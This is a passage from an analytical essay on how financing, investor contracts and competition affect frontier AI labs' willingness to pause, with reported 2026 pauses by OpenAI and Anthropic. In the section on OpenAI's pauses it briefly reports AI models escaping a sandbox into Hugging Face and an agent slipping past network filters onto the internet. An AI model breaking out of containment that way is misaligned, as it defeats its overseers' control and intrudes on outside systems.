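OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business in the reorganisation of October 2025, which followed agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Variant, a safety committee at the non-profit can in principle halt an unsafe release. This power wouldn't by itself stop a training run, which matters if a model is dangerous before anyone proposes to release it.

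Anthropic's trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion. If a three-month delay reduced OpenAI's value by 2.8 per cent, the figure estimated earlier for Anthropic, the foundation's stake would lose $3.6 billion. Variant sees a conflict of interest, since the foundation gains from the commercial success it may have to limit. But the stake was only about 26 per cent of a company then valued at $500 billion, and Variant cites the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which owns about 28 per cent of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, as a good example of separating control from money. A charity that owns a quarter of a lab can still put its mission first, though it will have less to spend on other good causes if a pause lowers the lab's value.

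Public benefit corporation law would protect a board that paused its lab, but would hardly force a board to pause. Delaware's courts check that directors considered the public benefit, but let them decide how much weight to give it. Members of the public can't sue, but shareholders can if they hold 2 per cent of the company, or $2 million of stock if it is listed. Even then, they can only win an order to change course, not damages. Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission failed in May 2026 because he filed it too late, so no court has yet ruled on whether that mission binds the company.

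### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it fired Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and cloud supplier. Altman returned five days after he was fired, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) recounts that their successors came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

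Reversing the decision required no change to OpenAI's rules. The directors had the right to stand firm, but they would have been left in charge of a company with few staff. The staff's threat to resign was credible because Microsoft was ready to employ them and had the chips they needed to continue their work. Engineers need a company's computing power to train a frontier model, so a threat to resign is much weaker if no other company has enough of it and wants to continue the work.

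Variant also treats the crisis as evidence that the safety committee isn't independent of the managers it has to check. That reading is too simple, because the 2023 directors were independent enough to fire the chief executive but lacked support from the staff and from Microsoft.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety pauses, because the board hadn't ordered one. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, and that one described the dismissal as an attempt to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Staff who defend a popular boss won't necessarily resist a pause in training, and some of the engineers might have asked for it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's safety team, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

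If the chief executive orders the pause, staff who object have no obvious leader whose return they could demand. The closest parallel to November 2023 would be Anthropic's board dismissing Dario Amodei for refusing to pause. The precedent is discouraging for such a board, and Amodei, with six co-founders beside him, would probably be even harder to remove than Altman was.

### Founders who can outvote their investors

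Competition among investors has given some AI founders more formal control. In the deals Goodwin described in May 2026, founders asked for a majority of board seats, or for seats with extra votes, and could keep these rights after they stopped working at the company. Their shares typically carried ten votes each. Some also obtained vetoes over future financings and over hiring and firing executives. A founder with a veto over financings could turn down one whose milestones would make a pause too expensive.

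Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, is an extreme case. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) cites press reports that a planned $2 billion round would have given Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. She could then have paused the company alone, or kept it going against the wishes of every other director.

Investors were willing to consider this partly because they risked little. One told Garfinkle that if the lab failed, a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion or two to hire the team, which would return the investors' money. For the same reason, investors with a liquidation preference might be fairly calm about a pause, as long as the team stayed together.

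However, founders have to earn these rights again in later rounds. If a company's performance has been mediocre, Garfinkle writes, new investors will ask for more traditional terms. A founder who pauses a lab that is short of cash could therefore lose the power to keep it paused. The founders of Anthropic don't face this risk, because new shares don't reduce their 50.1 per cent.

### Whether safety-minded control lasts

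The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for the way a listed company sheds its social commitments under market pressure. A bidder might offer $110 for shares that trade at $100, planning to raise profits by cutting safety work. A shareholder with one vote in a million knows that refusing won't save the safety work, so they take the extra $10. If enough others reason the same way, the bidder wins, even though most of them would have preferred a careful company. Managers who see this coming may cut the safety work themselves so that a bidder has nothing to gain.

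The founders' share in Anthropic prevents anyone from buying a majority of the general vote on the stock market. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure will instead come from "superstakeholders", the staff and big technology companies to whom OpenAI and Anthropic have given equity. They want profits as much as any shareholder does, and a lab can hardly replace them, so weakening shareholders' votes does little to restrain them. The article predicts that both companies will drift towards profit as a result.

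It also discusses who will supervise Anthropic's trustees. The company's legal advisers say that Anthropic can sue them, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the business, but they are unlikely to sue trustees for letting it make money unsafely.

The events of November 2023 fit this theory, but they cover only one week at one company. Anthropic provides some evidence against the theory. It told investors that it had passed up image and video generation, which it considered commercially attractive, to keep its computing power for research and safety. But a company short of chips might have done the same for purely commercial reasons. Anthropic can also rewrite its scaling policy, so the policy can't stop a drift that the company's leaders have come to accept.

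The case for independent control is that some decisions affect people far beyond the company that makes them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for creating trustees with no financial interest in the outcome. Variant cites research finding that foundation-owned companies earn about as much as comparable investor-owned firms, take less risk and survive much longer. This is encouraging, but a frontier lab needs far more outside money than an established drug or chocolate maker. Two law professors, Fan and Nguyen, want company law to require every AI start-up to have a board-level AI safety committee, which would at least stop investors from bargaining the committee away.

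Gad Weiss, a legal scholar writing for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, doubts that independent control would make start-ups safer. Investors, founders and cloud companies would keep their informal influence because the lab would still need what they provide. Independent directors have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but often know less about the product, so they may miss a danger a founder would see. Weiss expects such a structure to hurt most start-ups more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, whose fame helps them attract money and talent, and suggests it may work mainly as publicity.

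The point about knowledge is serious if directors have to discover a danger themselves, but it matters less if testers have already found one and the directors only have to decide whether to act on it. A safety committee with its own testing budget would reduce the problem further, in the same way as the board that raised its chance of finding out from 20 to 60 per cent.

People appointed to protect a company's mission can also do harm. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, conclude that the board hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what it stood for. They think this kind of risk can explain why Anthropic gave investors a "kill switch" over its trust. Variant draws a different lesson, that the board's powers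 held for 25 years and failed only when the brand's new owner, Magnum, removed the independent directors in late 2025. On either account, the board's power depended on who could dismiss its members. At Anthropic, the agreement that determines who can dismiss the trustees is not public.

### Whose losses count

The fourth premise depends on what a pause would cost the people in charge. Anthropic's trustees have no shares to lose. Its founders own about 240 million each, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. The table applies two of the earlier estimates of how far a pause might reduce Anthropic's value:

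| Effect of the pause | Loss per founder | Part that charity would lose | What the founder would still keep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three-month delay, value falls 2.8% | $0.6bn | $0.4bn | $3.9bn |
| Lasting slowdown, value falls 43% | $8.6bn | $6.9bn | $2.3bn |

The pledge makes greed a less likely motive for refusing to pause, since few people would risk a catastrophe to keep $3.9 billion instead of $2.3 billion. But the seven founders' charities would lose a total of $48 billion in the worse case, and a founder who expects that money to save lives has an unselfish reason not to pause.

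Ordinary employees can't order or forbid a pause, but the lab can hardly do without them, so their losses also count with whoever decides.

Outside investors' losses are a weak deterrent to a pause at Anthropic. The company has enough cash for a long pause, its largest outside investors have no general vote, and its founders can outvote everyone else. A strong deterrent is more plausible at OpenAI, which will need new money within a few years. Its foundation can block a release but can't make anyone buy shares. A strong deterrent is most plausible at a young lab, where a founder who pauses might lose both the next funding round and control of the company.

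## What recent pauses show about money and competition

OpenAI paused first in 2026, and then paused again, even though it needs outside investors more than Anthropic does and financing should therefore make it more reluctant to pause. Anthropic insisted in August that it had no need to stop, but in November it postponed training its next model without an accident having forced it to.

| Announced in 2026 | What the lab stopped or delayed | Length | Trigger |
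|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's release of its Astra model | Five weeks at most | Signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking |
| 18 August | Some of OpenAI's training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | A break-in by its own models, and the worry about Astra |
| 25 September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | An AI agent that got out onto the internet |
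| 30 November | Anthropic's training of its next generation, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training, open-ended for releases | No incident |

### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system for testing, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the work resume one job at a time.

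On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold that day, as were many smaller jobs.

The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was practising information searches when it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, the date given in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on stayed available during the pause. OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run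 and start a new one, so it presumably lost much of the computing time already used.

OpenAI hasn't said how much either pause cost. It says that its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that the September pause did hurt its competitive position, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports. The direct cost was probably small for a company of its size. At the rate it expects to burn cash in 2026, OpenAI spent about $3.1 billion in those 25 days, or 2.4 per cent of the $130 billion on its balance sheet. It would have spent nearly all of that $3.1 billion without pausing.

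The new safeguards could cost more over time than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If it spent $5 billion a year on running those models (an invented figure), monitoring would add about $1 billion a year. A lab can cover a two-week pause from its savings, but it has to fund a permanent expense every year, and investors will see the effect on its profit margin.

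These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the financing argument, that a lab dependent on investors can't stop at all. OpenAI stopped while it was preparing for a listing and about to look for new money. But a 25-day pause hardly tests whether the argument holds for a pause of six months or a year. OpenAI kept all its products on sale, and Amazon had already paid its $35 billion, so no known instalment depended on training during those weeks.

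OpenAI may also have lost less by pausing than it would have by carrying on. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The company's head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had already gone. After a break-in at another company, a lab that carries on also risks lawsuits and angry customers. The pause doesn't show whether OpenAI would have stopped for a danger that only its own testers had seen.

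The delay to Astra comes a little closer to that case. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which its safety framework requires stronger protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was on sale by 11 September, and that customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI therefore lost at most five weeks of Astra sales. It was also short of chips, so it might not have been able to serve all those customers any sooner.

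### A restricted release and a forced suspension

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and that Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called the company "deliberately more conservative" about that release.

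Although this deployment hold cost Anthropic sales on paper, restricting a model can also help a company sell it. A lab short of chips can reserve its most expensive model for the customers who will pay most. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking for general sale is also excellent advertising, even if the company is sincere about the danger.

Anthropic's finances show no sign of damage from its decision not to sell Mythos to everyone in April. Its annualised revenue grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May, when it raised its last private round. Revenue might have grown even faster without the restriction, but it evidently didn't deter investors.

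In June, a government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models. Because the suspension was forced, it can show what taking products off sale costs a lab, but not whether the lab would have suspended them voluntarily. The cost seems to have been bearable, since Anthropic took in more revenue in the three months after June than in the first half of the year, and it went ahead with its listing.

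Investors should also be less suspicious of a forced pause than of a voluntary one. A lab whose new model has failed can claim to have paused for safety, but it can't easily invent a government order. But an order may make investors fear more orders, which a voluntary pause would not. Anthropic's success in raising money after June is therefore only weak evidence of how investors would treat a lab that voluntarily withdrew a popular product.

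### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November is more informative because no order or accident prompted it. The company delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

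Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters for detecting misuse, which has delayed some launches. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

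In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. If so, it would lose almost nothing from the announced delay. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle because a company that intended to resume at full speed in January would be unlikely to move senior people off the work.

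Even if the delay is entirely real, it doesn't show that Anthropic would withdraw a product. Its existing models are still on sale and bringing in money. The company might use the spare chips to serve customers, which could raise sales for a few weeks. The hold on new releases would cost it more if it lasts, because customers who want a better model can buy one elsewhere.

The delay suggests that a lab can slow down without an accident forcing it to. It also goes further than Anthropic's prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying the company would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, without waiting for an agreement with anyone.

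### How investors reacted

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) appeared at about the time the American stock markets opened on 30 November. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 per cent that day and reached a record on 4 December.

The share-price reaction does not show that investors like pauses. If a six-week delay only postponed Anthropic's profits, the company's value would fall by about 1.3 per cent, or roughly $16 billion. The shares moved by twelve times as much, which would have hidden an effect of that size. They were also about to join a large index, and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on AI within hours of Amodei's announcement, which may have eased fears that Anthropic would fall behind. Still, the reaction rules out a panic, because investors who thought the delay had wrecked Anthropic's growth would have sold.

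OpenAI had a much worse autumn. Its revenue stalled and it had to shrink its funding round. Both problems came after the August pause, so someone could cite them as proof that investors punish pauses.

Investors blamed OpenAI's spending and its opaque accounts, although the timing suggests that the pauses played a part. The revenue estimate that OpenAI corrected in September was already too high in August, and a pause in training does not take away revenue from existing customers. The pauses could still have hurt OpenAI more slowly. If the lost weeks made the model it released in November worse, they may have contributed to that model's poor reception and so to the flat sales. OpenAI's remark about a competitive cost fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that the pauses weakened the model.

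OpenAI raised some new money after both pauses. By early November, investors had put in $11 billion, at a higher valuation than in March. The third premise, that a pause puts funding at risk, therefore looks weak for pauses of a few weeks. There is almost no evidence from 2026 about longer pauses.

### The promise that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic once promised to pause even if nobody else did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to stop training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. In the same policy, Anthropic said it would manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause if necessary.

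The promise had an exception from the start. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover ordinary rivals. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that its models would then add little to the total risk.

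In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, less careful rivals would take the lead. Critics attributed the change to financial pressure, arguing that investors had come to expect such fast growth that Anthropic could no longer keep its commitment.

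The policy's history gives Anthropic's explanation some support. The policy already made exceptions to account for other developers when Anthropic's revenue was tiny by today's standards, so the company didn't invent its worry about rivals as an excuse in 2026. But critics can point out that in the months after it dropped the promise, Anthropic took on take-or-pay commitments that it needs rapid growth to meet. Those contracts would have been hard to reconcile with a promise to stop for as long as safety required.

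On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the centre counted more than 1,000 within a week. Investors still bought the shares, and the charge that Anthropic moves too fast isn't likely to put off a shareholder who wants growth.

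Amodei's view falls between the old promise and a refusal to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He also writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts only part of this, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

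### Is it money or rivals?

If a need for money keeps labs from pausing, as Anthropic's critics think, labs with plenty of cash should pause more readily. Another $50 billion should make little difference if the obstacle is competition, as Anthropic says.

Competition seems to explain the events of August better than money does. OpenAI paused even though it had less financial room than Anthropic. The two labs had similar amounts of cash that autumn, but OpenAI was using it up much faster. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

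The comparison is unfair, though, because OpenAI had the more serious accident. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, but only after somebody had accidentally given them internet access. And Anthropic did slow some work. 北京商报 reported in September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. The size of the danger may explain who stopped in August better than money or competition does.

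Anthropic's November delay is weaker evidence for the role of finance than its timing suggests. Anthropic announced the six-week delay less than two weeks after its listing had raised a huge sum, but it could already have afforded a far longer pause. The listing therefore made the delay only slightly more affordable.

The listing could also have mattered because a company about to sell shares has a special reason to avoid bad news. If an earlier announcement had lowered the offer price by 5 per cent, Anthropic would have received about $4.6 billion less for the same number of shares. Once it had sold them, that risk was gone. Amodei says only that the company decided on the delay "recently", so outsiders can't tell whether it did so before or after the offering.

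Competition can also explain the November pause. OpenAI had already lost several weeks, so a delay would do less harm to Anthropic's competitive position. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic also worries less about Chinese companies than it used to, because American labs have made their models harder to copy.

In their own statements, the labs mostly blame rivals for the difficulty of pausing. OpenAI described the downside of its September pause as competitive. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab that is three months ahead, a six-week pause uses up half the lead, however much cash it has. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would let companies take time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

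For executives, blaming competitors sounds better than admitting that a pause would lower the share price, and it strengthens the case for rules that would bind those competitors too. But the complaint has some merit. When OpenAI announced its September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Unless a government restrains every lab, one that slows down has to assume that some of its rivals won't.

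Google DeepMind's example suggests that a lab can face competitive pressure even when it doesn't depend on outside financing. DeepMind can rely on Alphabet's profits, so it should be the readiest of the three labs to slow down if fundraising is the main obstacle. Yet Constantin notes that it credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models the day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on self-improvement. This is only one public statement, which may not reflect DeepMind's private decisions, and Alphabet has shareholders of its own.

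### How rivals' progress becomes a financial problem

Financial and competitive pressure are hard to separate for a lab that has to raise money, because falling behind rivals lowers the price at which it can next sell shares. Suppose investors value a lab at $1 trillion, and it pauses for three months. If its rivals pause as well, investors might still value it at $970 billion afterwards. If the rivals carry on and overtake it, they might value it at $600 billion. To raise $20 billion, the lab would have to sell 2.0 per cent of itself in the first case and 3.2 per cent in the second.

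With cash in the bank, the lab wouldn't have to sell at the lower price, but staff, founders and other shareholders would still lose the other $370 billion on paper. This is one reason money alone may not make a lab willing to pause, even when the motive is entirely financial.

Money also affects competition, because investors pay for the chips with which labs try to overtake one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, treats money and competition as a single problem, a race "to win market share and attract investor cash", and points out that Anthropic was winning it while Amodei called for restraint. If every lab received an extra $50 billion, each could afford a longer pause, but each would also face rivals with $50 billion more to spend on chips. Extra cash could therefore make it easier for a lab to pause if only that lab received it, but harder if every lab did.

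Some of the fear of rivals has nothing to do with money. RogerDearnaley describes a lab whose leaders see an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if they develop powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. They expect that stopping alone and letting a rival take over would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, so they would refuse to pause even if it cost them nothing. Their 80 per cent estimate is the weak point, because the leaders of every lab can believe that they are the careful ones, and they can't all be right.

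### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Two offers would settle whether money or competition keeps a particular lab from pausing. In the first, someone promises to cover all the lab's losses from a six-month pause, including the fall in the value of its shares, while its rivals carry on. If the lab accepts, money had been stopping it. If it refuses, its leaders want to stay ahead for some reason other than money. In the second, its rivals agree to pause for the same six months, but nobody covers the lab's losses. If the lab still refuses to pause, it probably needs the growth to pay its bills.

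Nobody has made the first offer. The second is closer to possible, since both Altman and Amodei say they want the industry to slow down together. If a lab publicly asked for a joint slowdown and then turned down a workable one, that would be strong evidence that rivals were not its main obstacle to slowing down.

Records from inside the labs would also help. Board papers on a proposed pause would point to finance if they focused on the next funding round or the share price, and to competition if they focused on how many weeks ahead a competitor was. It would be particularly useful to know when Anthropic decided on its delay and whether anyone had proposed an earlier date.

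January will bring a smaller test of whether competition or finance has more influence. If Anthropic starts pretraining on time without having met its new safety standard, competition is the likelier cause if a rival released a much better model in December while Anthropic's share price held steady. Financial pressure is the likelier cause if the shares fell by a third and no rival gained ground. But a rival's success is one of the things most likely to make the shares fall, so both may well happen in the same week, which would make it hard to tell which was the cause.

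## Contract terms that could protect a pause

A lab and its investors can agree in advance how a safety pause will affect the lab's funding. If they wait until a pause has begun, the lab may be short of cash, and the investors can ask for something in return for agreeing to new terms. A contract can reduce the lab's financial loss from pausing, though its leaders must still decide how seriously to take a danger.

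Companies already use most of the useful terms, though usually for other purposes:

| Term | Pressure it relieves | Existing use | Change that would protect a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and targets that stop running | Missed milestones | Extensions for wars, strikes and official orders | Add certified safety pauses |
| Money committed in advance | Financing risk | Amazon's and Google's promises to Anthropic | Drop conditions that a pause would break |
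| Minimum cash reserve | Short runway | Lenders' covenants | Let the lab spend the reserve during a pause |
| Right to suspend or resell computing capacity | Take-or-pay bills | SpaceXAI's 90-day cancellation right | Let the lab postpone capacity without giving it up |
| Exceptions to anti-dilution protection | Down rounds | Shares issued to staff | Exempt a round held soon after a pause |
| Standby finance or insurance | Lost revenue | Bank credit lines, product-recall insurance | Treat a pause as a reason to pay |

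No term that OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed makes these changes for a safety pause. Both companies keep parts of their contracts secret, so such a term may exist.

### A clause that stops the clock

Suppose an investor has promised a lab $5 billion if it earns $60 billion in a calendar year. The contract could add:

> If the company takes a product off sale because of a serious danger, and the independent certifier confirms the danger, the months of the hold do not count towards the twelve-month revenue test. The deadline moves later by the same number of months, up to six. The investor may not treat the hold as a breach of this contract.

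In this hypothetical case, the lab earns $5 billion a month. At the end of April it finds a danger and takes all its products off sale for four months. Sales return to normal in September, but revenue for the year is only $40 billion.

| Rule | Revenue that counts | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| No protection | $40bn | The lab misses the target and the investor can keep the $5bn |
| Skip the four certified months | $60bn | The lab receives the $5bn four months late |
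| Scale up the eight open months | $60bn | The lab receives the $5bn on time |

Under the second rule, the test covers January to April, September to December, and the following January to April. The third rule multiplies $40 billion by 12/8. It is better for the lab, but the investor has to pay after seeing only four months of sales since the hold.

Some customers may never come back. If sales after the hold were only $4.5 billion a month, the lab would take in $56 billion over the twelve counted months and miss the target despite the clause. The two sides could allow for this by lowering the target by 10 per cent after a certified hold. The lab would then need $54 billion, which it could reach with sales of $4.25 billion a month after the hold.

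A training pause needs a different remedy because sales continue, so skipping those months would not help the lab. The pause hurts the lab if its target was set on the assumption that it would have a new model. If the target were due to rise from $60 billion to $80 billion, the contract could delay the increase by the length of the pause.

The contract would also have to say whether repair work counts as training. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a way to classify a lab's uses of computing power that should still work when companies relabel their projects. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. An investor would probably want the same bias, but a lab would want its repair work excluded.

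Extending a deadline helps least when the milestone is a capability, as some people guessed was the case with Amazon's undisclosed condition for OpenAI. The lab gets more time, but it still receives the money only if it builds a model with that capability.

### Paying the bills in the meantime

The clause saves the $5 billion instalment without replacing the $20 billion of lost sales. If the same lab has costs of $4.5 billion a month, it needs $18 billion to get through the hold. It could secure that money in several ways, and the prices below are as hypothetical as the lab:

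- *A cash reserve.* If the cash earns 4 per cent and shareholders expect 12 per cent, holding $18 billion costs them about $1.4 billion a year.
- *A credit line.* At a fee of 0.5 per cent, the line costs $90 million a year while the lab doesn't use it. After a pause, the lab has to repay what it borrowed, with interest.
- *Insurance.* If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a hold each year, the insurer needs $900 million a year in premiums before its own costs and profit. The lab repays nothing.

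A reserve is useful only if the lab may spend it. If an ordinary covenant required a minimum balance of $18 billion, a lab with $20 billion could spend only $2 billion, so the covenant would have to stop applying during a certified pause. Some banks can also refuse to lend after a "material adverse change" in the borrower's business, so the terms of a credit line should exclude safety pauses from that definition.

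Insurance is the least developed of these. Business-interruption policies usually pay only after physical damage, such as a fire. Product-recall insurance is a closer model, since it can cover a food company's cost of withdrawing a contaminated product. But insurers can estimate how often food companies find contamination, whereas frontier labs have paused only a handful of times, so a pause would be harder to price. An insurer might also face claims from several labs at once if they all found the same danger. It would probably leave the first few weeks of any pause uninsured, so that pausing still cost the lab money.

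A right to suspend computing contracts would reduce the sum the lab needs to fund a pause. Suppose the lab spends $1 billion a month on training chips. If it could move four months of those payments to the end of the contract, it would need $14 billion instead of $18 billion. The supplier would charge for this right and might need its lenders' consent to grant it.

Planning can provide some of the same protection for free. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, cites advice from Shevlane and colleagues that developers should decide in advance which projects will use computers left idle by a pause, and should avoid promising release dates. A lab that followed the advice on release dates would refuse any tranche that depended on launching a model by a fixed day.

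An exception to anti-dilution protection matters less than the other terms unless existing investors hold a full ratchet. In the earlier down-round example, an exception for rounds held within a year of a certified pause would leave founders and staff owning one percentage point more of the company under the usual weighted average, and almost ten points more under a full ratchet.

### Clinical holds and trial safety boards

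Drug companies have long had to finance work that someone may stop for safety reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. The company may proceed once the FDA accepts that the problem is fixed, and the FDA must answer within 30 days of receiving the company's complete response to the hold.

A company that buys the rights to a drug often has to reach each stage of development by a set date. The licence may extend that date if a regulator imposes a hold, which protects the trial's schedule. Some investment agreements instead make the next payment conditional on there being no hold, which protects the investor's option to abandon the project. An AI lab would want a term like the one in the licence, so that its deadlines are extended if it pauses.

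A deadline without an extension can be very expensive. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $9 a share, about $6.4 billion, if the FDA approved three drugs by certain dates. Pandemic travel restrictions delayed a factory inspection, and the FDA approved one of the drugs 36 days late, so the shareholders got none of it. Their representative sued, alleging that Bristol had stalled, which the company denied. Whether or not Bristol stalled, it had little reason to hurry, because it would save $6.4 billion if a deadline passed.

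Many large trials also have an independent safety board of doctors and statisticians. The board can see which patients received the drug, while the company can't, and it recommends whether to continue. In December 2006, the board for Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib counted 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug but ended the programme the same day. Its shares fell by about a tenth when the market reopened.

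Pfizer's safety board could only advise, but its advice would have been very hard to ignore because the board had no stake in the drug, knew something the managers didn't, and had a regulator's backing. A board at an AI lab would usually know less than the engineers, and in most cases no regulator could enforce its advice. Pfizer also had income from many other products. The young drug companies that Guedj and Scharfstein studied kept developing weak drugs even though their industry already had safety boards, so a board doesn't remove the temptation to continue.

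### Would a failing lab call its failure a safety pause?

Investors' main objection to a pause clause is that a lab with a disappointing model could invent a danger, suspend its deadlines and keep its funding. In the earlier example of 100 projects, 6 sound ones and 42 failing ones announced a pause, and the investor stopped funding all 48.

An independent certifier can help the investor distinguish real pauses from failing projects. Suppose it approves all six real pauses and only 5 per cent of the 70 failing projects, or 3.5. The chance that a project with a certified pause is sound is then 6 / (6 + 3.5), or about 63 per cent. A further $4 billion would return about $9.5 billion on average, so the investor would provide the money.

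| | Sound | Failing | Chance of success | Does the investor pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Certified pause | 6 | 3.5 | 63% | Yes |
| Claim refused | 0 | 38.5 | 0% | No |
| Carry on | 24 | 28 | 46% | Yes |

With these invented odds, the investor's average gain rises from $0.52 billion to $1.04 billion per project, so it should be willing to pay up to about half a billion dollars per project for the certifier's work.

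The table assumes that failing labs keep making false claims and get caught. If they expect a refusal, they may make no claim and continue their projects. The group that continues would then contain 24 sound projects and 66.5 failing ones, and its chance of success would drop to 26.5 per cent. The second payment would return $3.98 billion on average, slightly less than it costs. The investor would therefore fund the labs that paused and abandon the ones that didn't, an absurd result that follows from assuming the investor can see only whether a lab paused. Real investors also see sales and product tests, and they would need to keep monitoring them.

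A certifier might also be right about the danger and still mislead the investor, because a model that is good at hacking can fail commercially. If many failing labs had dangerous models, many would qualify for a certificate, and the 5 per cent figure would be far too low. The certifier would have to confirm that the lab paused because of the danger, or the investor would have to judge the lab's prospects separately.

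A contract can discourage founders from making false claims to justify a pause, much as the convertible security proposed by Cornelli and Yosha discourages them from making results look better than they are. It could bar founders from selling shares during a certified pause and for six months afterwards. A founder who knows the company is failing would then lose the last chance to sell at a good price, while one who expects it to recover could wait.

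### Who would certify the pause

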